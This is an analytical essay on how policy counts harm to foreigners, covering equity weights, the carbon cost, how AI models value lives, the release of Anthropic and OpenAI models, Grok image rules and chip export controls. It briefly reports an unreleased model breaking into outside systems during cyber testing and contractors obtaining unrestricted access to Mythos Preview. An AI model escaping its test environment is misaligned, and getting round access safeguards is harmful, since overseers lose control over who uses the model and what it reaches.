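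Governments approved the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* in Montreal that October, and a British minister told Parliament that it reflected the reservations about different values (Hansard, 1995). The summary also allowed analysts to separate efficiency from fairness, but called this valid for policy only if institutions exist, or governments can create them, to redistribute the costs of climate change. The Kaldor-Hicks test has the same weakness across borders, because it also separates efficiency from fairness.

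### Equity weights

Two years later, David Pearce helped to propose a way out. Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce (1997), in *The Aggregation of Climate Change Damages*, suggested that analysts keep the values people actually reveal but multiply each country's losses by an equity weight before adding them up. The weight corrects for the fact that a dollar matters more to someone who has few of them. A common form is:

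equity weight = (y_ref / y)^η

The exponent η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses importance as people get richer. Multiplying the value of a statistical life by the equity weight gives:

V_ref × (y / y_ref)^ε × (y_ref / y)^η = V_ref × (y / y_ref)^(ε − η)

If η equals ε, the exponent is zero and the result is V_ref for everyone. For example, if both equal 1 and incomes are $60,000 in the rich country and $1,500 in the poor one, the poor country's value is $250,000 and its equity weight is 40. The product is $10 million, the same as in the rich country.

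But the two exponents have different meanings and need not be equal. If ε is 1 but η is 0.5, the weight is 6.3 and a death in the poor country counts as $1.6 million. If η is 1.4, the weight is about 175 and the death counts as $44 million, more than four times as much as one in the rich country. Fankhauser and colleagues found that a uniform value is consistent with a wide range of reasonable views about welfare, but not all of them. An analyst who believes that lives count equally could use one value for every life and apply equity weights only to losses of money. The IPCC later described using an average value in this way and noted that it amounts to an exponent of 1.

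Equity weights also correct the earlier comparison between two economies. If the $15 billion economy has 10 million people earning $1,500 each, the cyberattack costs each of them $30, or 2% of their income. With η at 1, that loss counts as $1,200, the same as a 2% loss for someone earning $60,000. The total rises from $0.3 billion to $12 billion, well above California's threshold.

The choice of reference income has a large effect. If the analyst uses the poor country's income as the reference, its losses have a weight of 1 and the rich country's have a weight of one fortieth. The ratio between the two stays the same, but every weighted total is 40 times smaller, so the attack counts as $0.3 billion again and falls below the threshold. *Equity weighting and the marginal damage costs of climate change* found that the choice of reference region changed estimates of climate damage by two orders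 of magnitude. To avoid choosing whichever answer it preferred, a developer that used equity weights would have to apply them to benefits as well or fix the reference income in advance.

Anthoff and Tol (2007) argue in *On International Equity Weights and National Decision Making on Climate Change* that weights based on average world income shrink losses in a rich country, so its government would value harm to its own residents at less than they would pay to avoid it. They propose four alternatives, which range from respecting each country's sovereignty to compensating foreigners for the damage. Basing the weights on the deciding country's average income also solves this problem, because harm at home then keeps its ordinary value and harm to poorer people abroad gets a higher one.

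### Totals that stop at the border

Under domestic-only accounting, an analyst totals effects on a country's own residents and leaves out effects abroad. Since 2003, the main American guidance for agencies analysing major regulations has been Circular A-4, issued by the White House budget office. It directed agencies to focus on citizens and residents of the United States. If an agency chose to examine effects abroad, it had to report them separately.

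The Biden administration revised the circular in November 2023. Agencies still had to focus on Americans. But they could now include effects on foreigners in the main total in some circumstances, such as when those effects were a good stand-in for effects on Americans that the agency could not measure, or when counting them might encourage other countries to do the same. The revision also let agencies use equity weights and suggested an exponent of 1.4. On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the revision and bring back the 2003 version.

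The largest dispute over this choice was about the social cost of carbon, the money value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The Obama administration counted damage worldwide, and the first Trump administration counted only damage in the United States. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office compared the two estimates at the same 3% discount rate and found that the global figure was roughly $50 a tonne and the domestic figure roughly $7. A regulation that cut emissions at $20 a tonne would pass a cost-benefit test with the global figure but not with the domestic one.

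The Biden administration went back to counting global damage, at $51 a tonne of carbon dioxide, and its Environmental Protection Agency later raised the figure to $190. Most of that second increase came from a lower discount rate and newer damage estimates, not from giving more weight to harm abroad. In 2025 the second Trump administration disbanded the group of agencies that produced the estimates and told agencies to stop using such figures wherever the law allowed.

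Defenders of a domestic total argue that Congress passes laws for Americans, who pay for the regulations. If an agency adds benefits abroad, a rule can pass even if it leaves Americans worse off, and the headline figure may hide this from them. Reporting domestic and foreign effects separately would make any such loss visible. The 2003 circular only partly provides for this, because an agency can choose not to examine effects abroad at all.

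The argument for a global total is that carbon dioxide from an American power station harms people everywhere, so the United States is causing damage abroad, not merely declining to give aid. A domestic figure can also leave out damage that returns to the United States through trade, migration or war. American courts have been fairly receptive to counting damage abroad. In 2016 a federal appeals court let the Department of Energy use the global figure, and in 2020 a federal judge in California struck down a repeal of limits on methane leaks, partly because the government had ignored damage abroad.

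Reciprocity gives even a selfish government some reason to count harm in other countries. On the domestic estimate, every tonne that another country cuts spares Americans about $7 of damage. If American cuts lead other countries to cut too, Americans gain from both. But spending $50 to cut a tonne would pay off for Americans only if it led to cuts of roughly six tonnes elsewhere (7 × 7.1 ≈ 50). That demanding condition becomes easier to meet if $7 is too low, and harder if other countries would have acted anyway. For AI, the argument would cover harm to people in China, which has its own frontier developers, but not in Kenya.

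### Effects abroad in American AI policy

In January 2025, about two weeks before Trump's order on Circular A-4, the US Commerce Department published a rule limiting exports of advanced AI chips. The executive order that requires cost-benefit analysis of major rules exempts most foreign policy rules but not rules on exports of civilian goods, so the chip rule was not exempt merely because it dealt with other countries. The department justified the rule on grounds of American national security and foreign policy, and sorted countries largely by how much the United States trusted them.

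That method cannot measure much of what happens to people abroad. The rule might harm Kenyans by making a hospital in Nairobi wait longer for computing power. It might also benefit them by keeping a dangerous model away from someone who would have used it against them. Neither effect would change Kenya's group. The administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published that July, describes a race for global dominance in AI and promotes exports of American systems to allies. It treats foreigners mainly as customers, partners and rivals. It has no cost-benefit table, which is unsurprising for a strategy rather than a regulation. But neither document quantifies what residents of other countries stand to gain or lose.

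### How AI models themselves value lives

Developers and officials increasingly ask AI models to draft analyses and grade tests, so a model's own weighting of lives could enter an assessment without anyone choosing it. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure such weights in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They gave language models pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in two countries from a terminal illness, and made them pick the one they preferred. They used many such choices to estimate how much utility, or value, a model attached to each outcome. They then fitted a curve for each country, in which utility rose with the logarithm of the number of people, and used the curves to calculate how many lives in one country the model treated as equal to one life in another.

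In the results for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. Nigerian lives had the highest value among the countries compared, roughly 20 times that of American lives, followed by Pakistani and Indian lives. This is the reverse of the 1995 climate values, which were highest for people in rich countries. xAI cited the paper in its December 2025 framework to support the possibility of AI systems developing values that conflict with humanity's interests.

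The ratios are much less certain than they look, because the method turns small differences in utility into large ratios when a model's choices depend little on the number of people saved. If utility rises by b for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of that number, a fixed preference of size d for one country produces a ratio of e^(d/b). With d at 2.3, the ratio is about 10 if b is 1 but about 100 if b is 0.5. A model that slightly favours one answer, and whose choices barely change when the number saved rises from ten to a hundred, will therefore seem to value lives very unequally.

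Forcing a model to choose can also distort the results. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that models' apparent cultural preferences changed with minor details of how researchers asked the questions. When the researchers repeated a comparison of lives by nationality and let GPT-4o answer that it had no preference, the unequal pattern largely disappeared. A model that must choose between a Nigerian and an American may be showing a habit of answering more than a value it would act on. Still, a consistent habit could matter if an official forced a similar choice, for instance by asking the model to rank projects.

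In October 2025, a blogger who writes as Arctotherium applied the same method to newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast. Most models' answers still placed unequal value on different groups of people, while Grok 4 Fast's answers were close to equal. The test shares the method's weaknesses, and developers have since replaced all of those models. The results still suggest that unequal answers were not unique to GPT-4o and that training can reduce them.

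Mazeika and colleagues proposed to correct a model's values by training it to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, with profiles drawn from American census data. That is a reasonable way to represent the public on political questions within the United States. But if the same method were used to value a life in Lagos, simulated Americans would make the decision, much as residents' willingness to pay determines how much foreign lives count under Rowell and Wexler's default. A developer could instead draw the assembly from the whole world, or train the model to use the same value for every life and to show its user any weights it applies.

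## Release decisions: who is protected and who is exposed

A developer that has counted foreign harm correctly can still leave foreigners exposed when it decides how to release a model, because it chooses whom its safeguards cover and who may use the model to defend themselves.

### Anthropic's cost-benefit test

Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report estimates the risk that remains after Anthropic's safeguards and explains whether the company believes the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, make the final decision.

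In its February 2026 report, Anthropic judged the risks low and concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". The benefits it listed included discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits, research tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days, safety methods that other companies could copy, and advice to policymakers. It didn't total these benefits or break them down by country or between users and non-users. Readers therefore can't tell whether charities in Lagos received the discount as well as charities in Boston.

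Most of these benefits come from Anthropic's place among the leading AI companies rather than from any particular model. They are a poor guide for judging a single release, since a company can do good overall and still release a model that does more harm than good.

Anthropic ranks threats partly by expected damage, in which a death in Nairobi counts as much as one in Los Angeles. But it gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless it has a specific reason to think AI will change that. This is sensible where the historical record is good, but the record is thin for harms that only local-language newspapers reported. Anthropic also expects to hear from affected users about many of the most serious incidents that it doesn't monitor directly, but someone hurt by another person's use of a model may not know that a model was involved.

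In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In the same report, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic reckoned that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. Its estimates of the chance of a catastrophe caused by new biological weapons ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. The upper estimate is about 0.2% a year, which by the same arithmetic gives expected damage of at least tens of billions of dollars a year, though Anthropic's models would be responsible for only part of it. Mowshowitz thinks even the 1 in 50 estimate is too low.

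Anthropic again weighed this against a list of the good it had done, such as holding back its most dangerous model, supporting safety laws and publishing its own mistakes. It concluded that continuing passed a cost-benefit test. Mowshowitz remarks that the company can't be objective about this, which is true but would apply to any developer. The more practical problem is that Anthropic estimates some of the harm in dollars but only lists the benefits, so nobody outside the company can check the comparison. A Kenyan reader also can't tell whether Kenya is among the places that benefit.

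Anthropic could reply that nobody can sensibly divide the value of safety research among countries, and that invented figures would be worse than none. That is fair for research but less convincing for discounts, scientific tools and access to models, because the company knows roughly where its customers are.

### Residual risk at OpenAI

OpenAI's test for releasing a model leaves out benefits, at least formally. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI releases a highly capable model only if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. When it updated the framework in 2025, OpenAI explained that an internal safety advisory group reviews what a model can do and how well the safeguards work, assesses the remaining risk, and advises the company's leadership, which makes the decision.

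This should protect foreigners better than a cost-benefit test, because profits or convenience for American customers cannot offset deaths abroad. How much better depends on how staff interpret "sufficiently". Staff who think a model is very useful may accept a larger residual risk without writing down why. Under the framework, they also don't have to identify who would bear that risk.

OpenAI describes one safeguard as monitoring that catches malicious users before they have done "an unacceptable scale of harm". This allows for some victims before a malicious user is caught, and in a fraud or a cyberattack those victims are mostly non-users. If the monitoring works less well in Kiswahili than in English, there will be more such victims in Kenya.

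OpenAI may soon use a different test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after an unreleased model had entered outside systems during cyber testing, the company said it was rewriting its safety rules and had paused its largest planned run of one kind of training.

### Risk relative to competitors

Both companies allow for marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what other developers' models already pose. OpenAI's advisory group considers this existing danger in its ordinary decisions. If a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may also lower its own safeguards. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025)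 reported criticism of this clause.

Anthropic has moved in the same direction. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models became more dangerous. It dropped that unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead in building a model that could automate AI research, but only while it believes it has that lead. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on marginal risk.

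The argument is sometimes right. If anyone can already download a model that will help them attack a hospital, withholding a better-guarded model saves hardly anybody and may deprive the hospital of a useful defence. One company's restraint doesn't protect people abroad if attackers use another company's model.

But when several developers reason this way, each can be right about its own model while the total danger stays high. Suppose two factories on a river each release enough waste to kill the same five people in the next country. Either owner can truthfully say that a filter on one factory would save nobody, even though filters on both would save all five. In the same way, two developers with equally dangerous models can each report a marginal harm of zero while people abroad face the full danger. Protecting those people requires an agreement that binds both developers, and Anthropic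 calls for rules covering the whole industry.

The background danger also differs between countries. Imagine that a rival's model writes persuasive fraud messages in English but poor ones in Kiswahili, and that a new model writes both well:

| | Expected losses with the rival's model | With both models | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 100 | 105 | 5 |
| Nairobi | 10 | 60 | 50 |

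A developer that measured the background danger only in English would conclude that its model added little anywhere, and would miss nine tenths of the harm the model added in Nairobi. Neither company's policy requires a separate comparison for each country or language.

Outsiders have little power to correct such a mistake before release. Anthropic must seek an external review when a report on models that could automate AI research leaves out important information. The reviewers must be expert and independent, and they may publish their disagreements, but they cannot stop a release. Neither company gives foreign governments a formal role in the decision.

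### Who received Mythos Preview

A developer can also limit who gets a model through a staged release, which gives selected organisations access before, or instead of, the general public. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. About 50 partners in a programme called Project Glasswing began using it to find flaws in their own software before attackers could.

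Anthropic named 12 of these partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and left more than 40 others unnamed, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute also had access, and the institute published an evaluation that month. The European Union had to negotiate, and by early June it said Anthropic had offered it access.

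On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), many supplied power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware, and others maintained software that organisations around the world relied on. Each had to meet security requirements first. The original partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

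The announcement named none of the countries, so it doesn't show whether Africa or Latin America had any partners. A few Indian organisations joined, but Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that their names were not public. If the new partners came from fewer than 20 countries, more than 170 of the United Nations' 193 members had no partner in the group.

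Access has since widened. For its next generation, Anthropic (2026) offered one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and is available to the public in the countries Anthropic serves. Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards in a later version, Fable 5.1. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. A security team in Nairobi no longer has to be a Glasswing partner to get help from a powerful model, but it still needs Anthropic's approval to use Mythos.

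### Shared software and local systems

Project Glasswing protects many people outside it. When a partner repairs a flaw in a web browser, the browser's maker can send the repair to everyone who uses the browser, including people in countries with no partner. Foreigners and people who don't use Anthropic's models benefit greatly from this, without having to ask Anthropic for anything.

Partners elsewhere have no reason to examine software that only one country or organisation uses, and they usually wouldn't have permission to. For example, a tax office may run a program that a local contractor wrote 15 years ago, or a hospital may have connected well-made products in an unsafe way.

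A patch also protects only people who install it. Chatham House cites the 2017 worm that disrupted hospitals across England and hit more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide. Microsoft had released a patch about two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Releasing a patch can temporarily increase the danger to those who haven't installed it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw.

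Suppose three hospitals each have 100 serious flaws, 70 in software that is common worldwide and 30 in their own systems. Glasswing partners find and repair 80% of the shared flaws, or 56. A hospital outside the programme that installs every update still has 44 flaws, and one that installs only half the updates has 72. A hospital inside the programme that installs every update, and also finds and repairs 80% of the flaws in its own systems, has 20. The programme makes all three safer, but leaves the two outside it easier to attack than the one inside.

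Anthropic's choice of partners widens this difference. It looked for organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them an attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a good way to protect the most people with a limited number of places, but fewer than 20 countries have 100 million inhabitants. Even if everyone in Kenya depended on one payment system, an attack on it would affect only a little over half of the 100 million. Monetary thresholds put small countries at the same disadvantage.

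### For and against a narrow release

The main argument for keeping the group small is that each additional partner could leak access. If each organisation independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200 and over 99% with 5,000. A leak could be worst for countries outside the programme, which have had the least chance to find their own flaws. These countries may therefore be safer without access than if everyone had it.

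Releasing a model to only a small group is still dangerous, because a short list of partners doesn't guarantee control. Mowshowitz reports that a few contractors exploited a weakness to get a key to Mythos Preview and held unrestricted conversations with it. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low, but the incident supports careful vetting.

Anthropic also waited because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse while leaving defenders free to work. It said that finding more flaws would not help much unless people could verify and repair them, and that this had become the slowest part of the work. In the meantime, it offered outsiders a security product based on its weaker public models. A hospital in Nairobi with two overworked technicians might benefit more from someone who repairs its systems than from a list of 500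 flaws.

Chatham House is concerned that most governments and central banks in countries that have to wait could come to depend on American companies for their cybersecurity. They would also have to prepare for attacks without the information that insiders have. The US government, by contrast, had asked developers to let its agencies test new models for 30 days before release. Attacks spread between connected systems, so a poorly defended country can also endanger the partners that Anthropic chose to protect.

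Anthropic's forecast makes the delay more serious. In June it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced defensive tools. Project Glasswing then included about 200 organisations, at most one in a thousand of those. The argument for a narrow release weakens as rival models arrive, because restricting access to Mythos Preview no longer keeps its capabilities from attackers.

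Anthropic did not write the flawed software, so when it chooses whom to help first, it seems to be rationing aid rather than causing harm. But it built a model that could do great damage if it leaked, and it acknowledges that its work can speed up other developers. To the extent that it brought the danger forward, it owes people outside the programme some help in preparing for it.

Anthropic could provide that help without giving everyone the model. It could examine important systems for a foreign government and share only the results, or reserve access for national computer emergency teams that serve many small organisations. Either option would require trusting Anthropic or the national team with sensitive code, and some governments would refuse.

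Chatham House wants middle powers, the countries between the superpowers and the weakest states, to bargain together. They could use the existing network of AI institutes to share warnings and send response teams across borders. As customers, they have some influence over companies that want their trust. Each country could instead offer an American or Chinese company data, energy or favourable treatment in return for access, but this would not guarantee help in a crisis. The US government can also cut off foreign users, as its June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. Bargaining as a bloc suits countries such as Japan and Britain better than poorer ones with smaller markets, unless the larger countries insist that the others share in the gains.

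A developer can go further and not release a model at all. Axios reported that Anthropic had no plans to release an internal system, "Model 2", that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. Withholding a model keeps it from malicious customers, but outsiders still face the risk that it will be stolen or cause an accident during testing, and it gives them no direct help in defending themselves. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's security measures do not aim to keep out the most capable national governments.

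### Grok's location rule

xAI and X had to add protections to Grok after the public already had it. In mid-January 2026, about two weeks after users had digitally undressed Julie Yukari in a photo, X announced two restrictions. Grok's account on X would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes, whoever asked. X would also stop people from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only where such pictures were illegal.

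If the editing rule worked, it would protect a woman in Rio from users everywhere. The rule on generating pictures works differently. X estimates where the user is, usually from their internet connection, and refuses the request if the law there forbids the picture. Where the victim lives plays no part:

| Law where the user is | Law where the victim lives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids the picture | Forbids it | Blocked |
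| Forbids the picture | Allows it | Blocked |
| Allows the picture | Forbids it | Generated |
| Allows the picture | Allows it | Generated |

The third row covers a victim whose own country has tried to protect her. That country may have banned such pictures, but the ban only stops people who are there. Someone abroad can still make one and post it where her friends, employer and family will see it. X could hide the picture from viewers in her country, but people elsewhere would still see it, and a user in her own city could get around the block with a VPN.

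Blocking most users may achieve little, because one picture is enough to do the harm. Suppose 20 people want a picture of the same woman, and nine in ten users live where X blocks such pictures. If the 20 are a random sample of users, the chance that X blocks all of them is 12% (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). In the other 88% of cases, at least one person gets the picture and can send it to the rest.

X's rule is like a factory that filters only one of its two outlets. A company could respond to the European Union's ban on undressing tools in the same way, by turning on a safeguard only for users in Europe. The safeguard would then protect a woman in Rio from a user in Paris but not from a user in a country with no such law.

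Platforms have a good reason to follow local law in other cases. If X applied the strictest law in the world to everyone, a government that banned jokes about its president could silence people in every other country. Voters in different countries may reasonably want different limits on what they can say about those in power. A fake sexual picture of a private person is different because it wrongs someone who has not agreed to it and who may have no vote in the country where the user is.

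X could not easily solve this by applying the law of the victim's country instead. It would have to work out who was in each picture and where they lived, perhaps by searching for their face, which would further threaten their privacy. If X refused in every country to produce such pictures of real people, it would not need to know anyone's location. This would inconvenience some people with legitimate uses, such as a swimwear company whose models have consented, but X could make exceptions for those who prove consent. X was willing to apply its editing rule worldwide.

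## Export controls on chips, models and surveillance tools

Many governments require a licence to export certain goods, software or technical knowledge, and can block a company's sale to a foreign customer by refusing one. Exports affect people abroad, so a licence decision seems like a natural place to count harm to them. Whether officials do so depends on the legal test they apply.

### How officials decide on a licence

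Suppose a cancer hospital in São Paulo orders a large cluster of Nvidia's H200 chips in December 2026 to train a system that reads scans. The American exporter first checks the item, and finds these chips on the control list because of their high performance. It then checks the destination. Exports of such chips to Brazil began to require a licence on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The exporter must also know the end user, including where any parent company has its headquarters and whether anyone involved is on a government blacklist. Finally, it checks the end use, because renting spare capacity to Chinese companies could separately require a licence.

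The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then handles the application, and the State, Defense and Energy departments review it. Depending on the rule, officials start with a presumption of approval or denial, or they decide case by case. BIS added Brazil because of the risk of diversion, in which chips sold to one customer end up with another. Officials would therefore mainly consider whether the hospital's chips might end up serving China, and they could decide that without estimating how many patients would be diagnosed later if they refused the application.

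An American company could buy the same chips for a data centre across the street without the licence, because the rule exempts qualifying customers headquartered in the United States.

### Three tests and whose harm they count

The main purpose of American controls on advanced AI is to protect the United States. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the November rule by the need to stop uses that "threaten U.S. national security". These controls protect people abroad when the same danger threatens both them and Americans.

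American officials can restrict exports to protect human rights, which the 2018 statute behind the controls lists as one of their purposes. In 2019, the Commerce Department blacklisted several Chinese surveillance and AI companies over the repression of Uyghurs. But officials have to choose to use this power, and S&P Global (2026) reported in July that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had added nobody to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. BIS has also suspended a rule that would have extended the blacklist to companies owned by blacklisted firms, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (BIS, 2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, a subsidiary of a blacklisted camera maker may be able to buy products that its parent cannot.

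The European Union's Regulation 2021/821 comes closer to considering the people an export may hurt. Article 5 covers surveillance tools that are not on the Union's control list. An exporter needs a licence if the authorities tell it that the tools may be used for internal repression, or for serious violations of human rights or the law of war. If the exporter discovers such a use through its own checks, it must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. The article sets no minimum number of victims and does not limit where they live.

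Article 5 covers a much narrower range of items, only tools specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunications systems. Phone spyware clearly qualifies, but ordinary street cameras may not, even though police can do great harm with a network of them. The article therefore closes only part of the AI Act's export gap. If the company in Lyon exported a social scoring system that ranked people by their tax and welfare records, the authorities might decide it was not designed for covert surveillance. Member states can control other items on human rights grounds, but they don't have to. Even when an export needs a licence, the authorities can weigh the danger of repression against their foreign and security policy.

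The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, requires exporting states to assess harm abroad. Under Article 6, a state may not approve a sale of conventional arms if it knows that they would be used in genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks directed at civilians or certain other war crimes. Otherwise, under Article 7, it must assess whether someone could use the arms to commit or facilitate serious violations of human rights or the law of war. The people at risk may be citizens of the buying country or of its enemies. The exporting state must consider ways to reduce the danger, and must refuse the sale if an "overriding" risk remains.

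States disagree about what "overriding" means in Article 7 of the Arms Trade Treaty. The article also requires them to consider whether the arms would contribute to peace and security, so on one reading that benefit can outweigh a danger to civilians. New Zealand declared that it would refuse whenever the risk was substantial, and Switzerland declared that it would refuse whenever the harm was more likely than not. If officials saw a 30% chance that a buyer would shell a town, New Zealand would probably refuse the sale, but Switzerland's declaration would not require it to refuse. A third state might approve the sale because the buyer helps keep the peace in its region.

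The Arms Trade Treaty covers weapons such as tanks, combat aircraft, missiles and small arms, along with some of their parts. Officials who assess a missile also assess the AI that guides it, but a targeting model that an army buys separately probably falls outside the treaty. The United States signed the treaty in 2013 but never ratified it, and announced in 2019 that it would not.

| Test | What it covers | Whose harm counts | When officials must refuse |
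|---|---|---|---|
| American controls on advanced AI | Advanced chips and, briefly in 2026, two models | Mainly Americans | When the policy for that item and destination says so |
| EU Regulation 2021/821, Article 5 | Unlisted tools for covert surveillance | People anywhere who face repression or serious abuses | No fixed point |
| Arms Trade Treaty, Articles 6 and 7 | Conventional arms and some parts | People anywhere whom the arms endanger | When they know of planned atrocities, or an overriding risk remains |

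Foreigners thus do best under the two tests that cover the fewest AI products.

### Country limits and chip sales

American policy matters most for chips because it covers more than American exports. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also controls advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

The Biden administration used this reach to limit sales almost everywhere with its chip rule of January 2025, known as the diffusion rule. It wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers who accepted security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Eighteen allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Every other country, including Kenya, Brazil, Poland and Switzerland,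 was limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 2025 to 2027, although it could negotiate a higher limit and some approved companies could exceed the limit.

The limit was the same for every country in that middle group, whatever its population. India could have bought one chip for every 28,000 people, and Estonia one for every 28. But each buyer could have ordered the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without drawing on its country's allowance, so the cap would mainly have affected large data centres, and few hospitals or universities would have noticed it.

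Most of the rule was due to apply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, after protests from industry and partner governments, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Most of the rule was not formally repealed until November 2026.

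The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) gave Chinese buyers some access to advanced chips. Officials now decide case by case on exports to China of chips up to roughly the level of the H200. Before January 2026, they refused such exports by default. The exporter must certify that the sale will not make American customers wait longer for the same product, and that China will receive no more than half as many units as customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must keep out unauthorised remote users.

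These conditions protect American supply and security. None deals directly with what a buyer may do to people in China, though separate restrictions on blacklisted companies still apply. BIS estimated that the change would add 100 licence applications a year and 28.3 hours of paperwork, but it did not estimate the effect on anyone in Xinjiang.

The November 2026 rule deals with Chinese companies that rent American chips instead of buying them. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is suspected of selling them such access. An exporter now needs a licence for chips that it knows will go into a data centre providing companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries with more than the equivalent of about 760 H200s. The rule requires licences for sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore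 and Thailand.

Buyers in the Gulf need licences too, but the administration has been willing to grant them. In November 2025 it allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. A test like the Arms Trade Treaty's would also have required officials to ask whether either government might use the chips against civilians. That would have been a fair question about the Emirates, which has been accused of arming a Sudanese force that is itself accused of mass killings. UN investigators found the allegations credible, though the Emirates denies them. Officials might still have approved the sale, because a commercial data centre in Abu Dhabi may have nothing to do with the war in Sudan.

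### The humanitarian case for and against chip controls

The humanitarian case for controls is that governments use AI to find, arrest and kill people, and that more computing power lets them do so on a larger scale. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, found that local authorities in China bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protest. This is good evidence that such tools help a government suppress dissent, but weaker evidence for restricting the most advanced chips, because facial recognition runs on much cheaper ones. Controls on surveillance products are a better way to restrict facial recognition, and chip controls are better suited to uses that need enormous computing power, such as reading a whole population's messages.

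Chip controls also show little sign of having kept strong AI from the Chinese authorities. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that Chinese models can do most of what Claude Fable 5 does. They might have been even better without the controls, but nobody can observe that directly.

The case against controls is that chips also help people diagnose disease, forecast floods and run businesses. The diffusion rule would have capped chip exports to Kenya, even though Kenya had not threatened the United States or passed chips to China. Kenyans could still have rented computing power from American companies, but they would have depended on companies that the US government can order to cut them off.

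When the United States stops a factory in Taiwan from selling chips to a willing buyer in Brazil, it interferes in a trade between other people. I think it owes the Brazilian buyer a stronger reason for that than for keeping its own goods at home. A defender of controls might say that refusing to sell somebody a chip only withholds a benefit and does no harm, which is reasonable for chips made in an American factory but less convincing for chips made in Taiwan.

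The diffusion rule's limits never took effect, so the rule provides no evidence of how much loss they would have caused. The licences for Brazil and the four Asian countries are too recent to provide much evidence either. If BIS published how long hospitals and universities in those countries waited, and how many of them it refused, outsiders could begin to estimate the loss.

### The order to cut off foreign users of Claude

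On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it would need a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

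A foreign person here means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. The order therefore covered foreigners abroad and those in the United States on temporary visas, including those on Anthropic's own staff. A Canadian engineer working temporarily at an Ohio hospital would have lost access, even though the work protected American patients.

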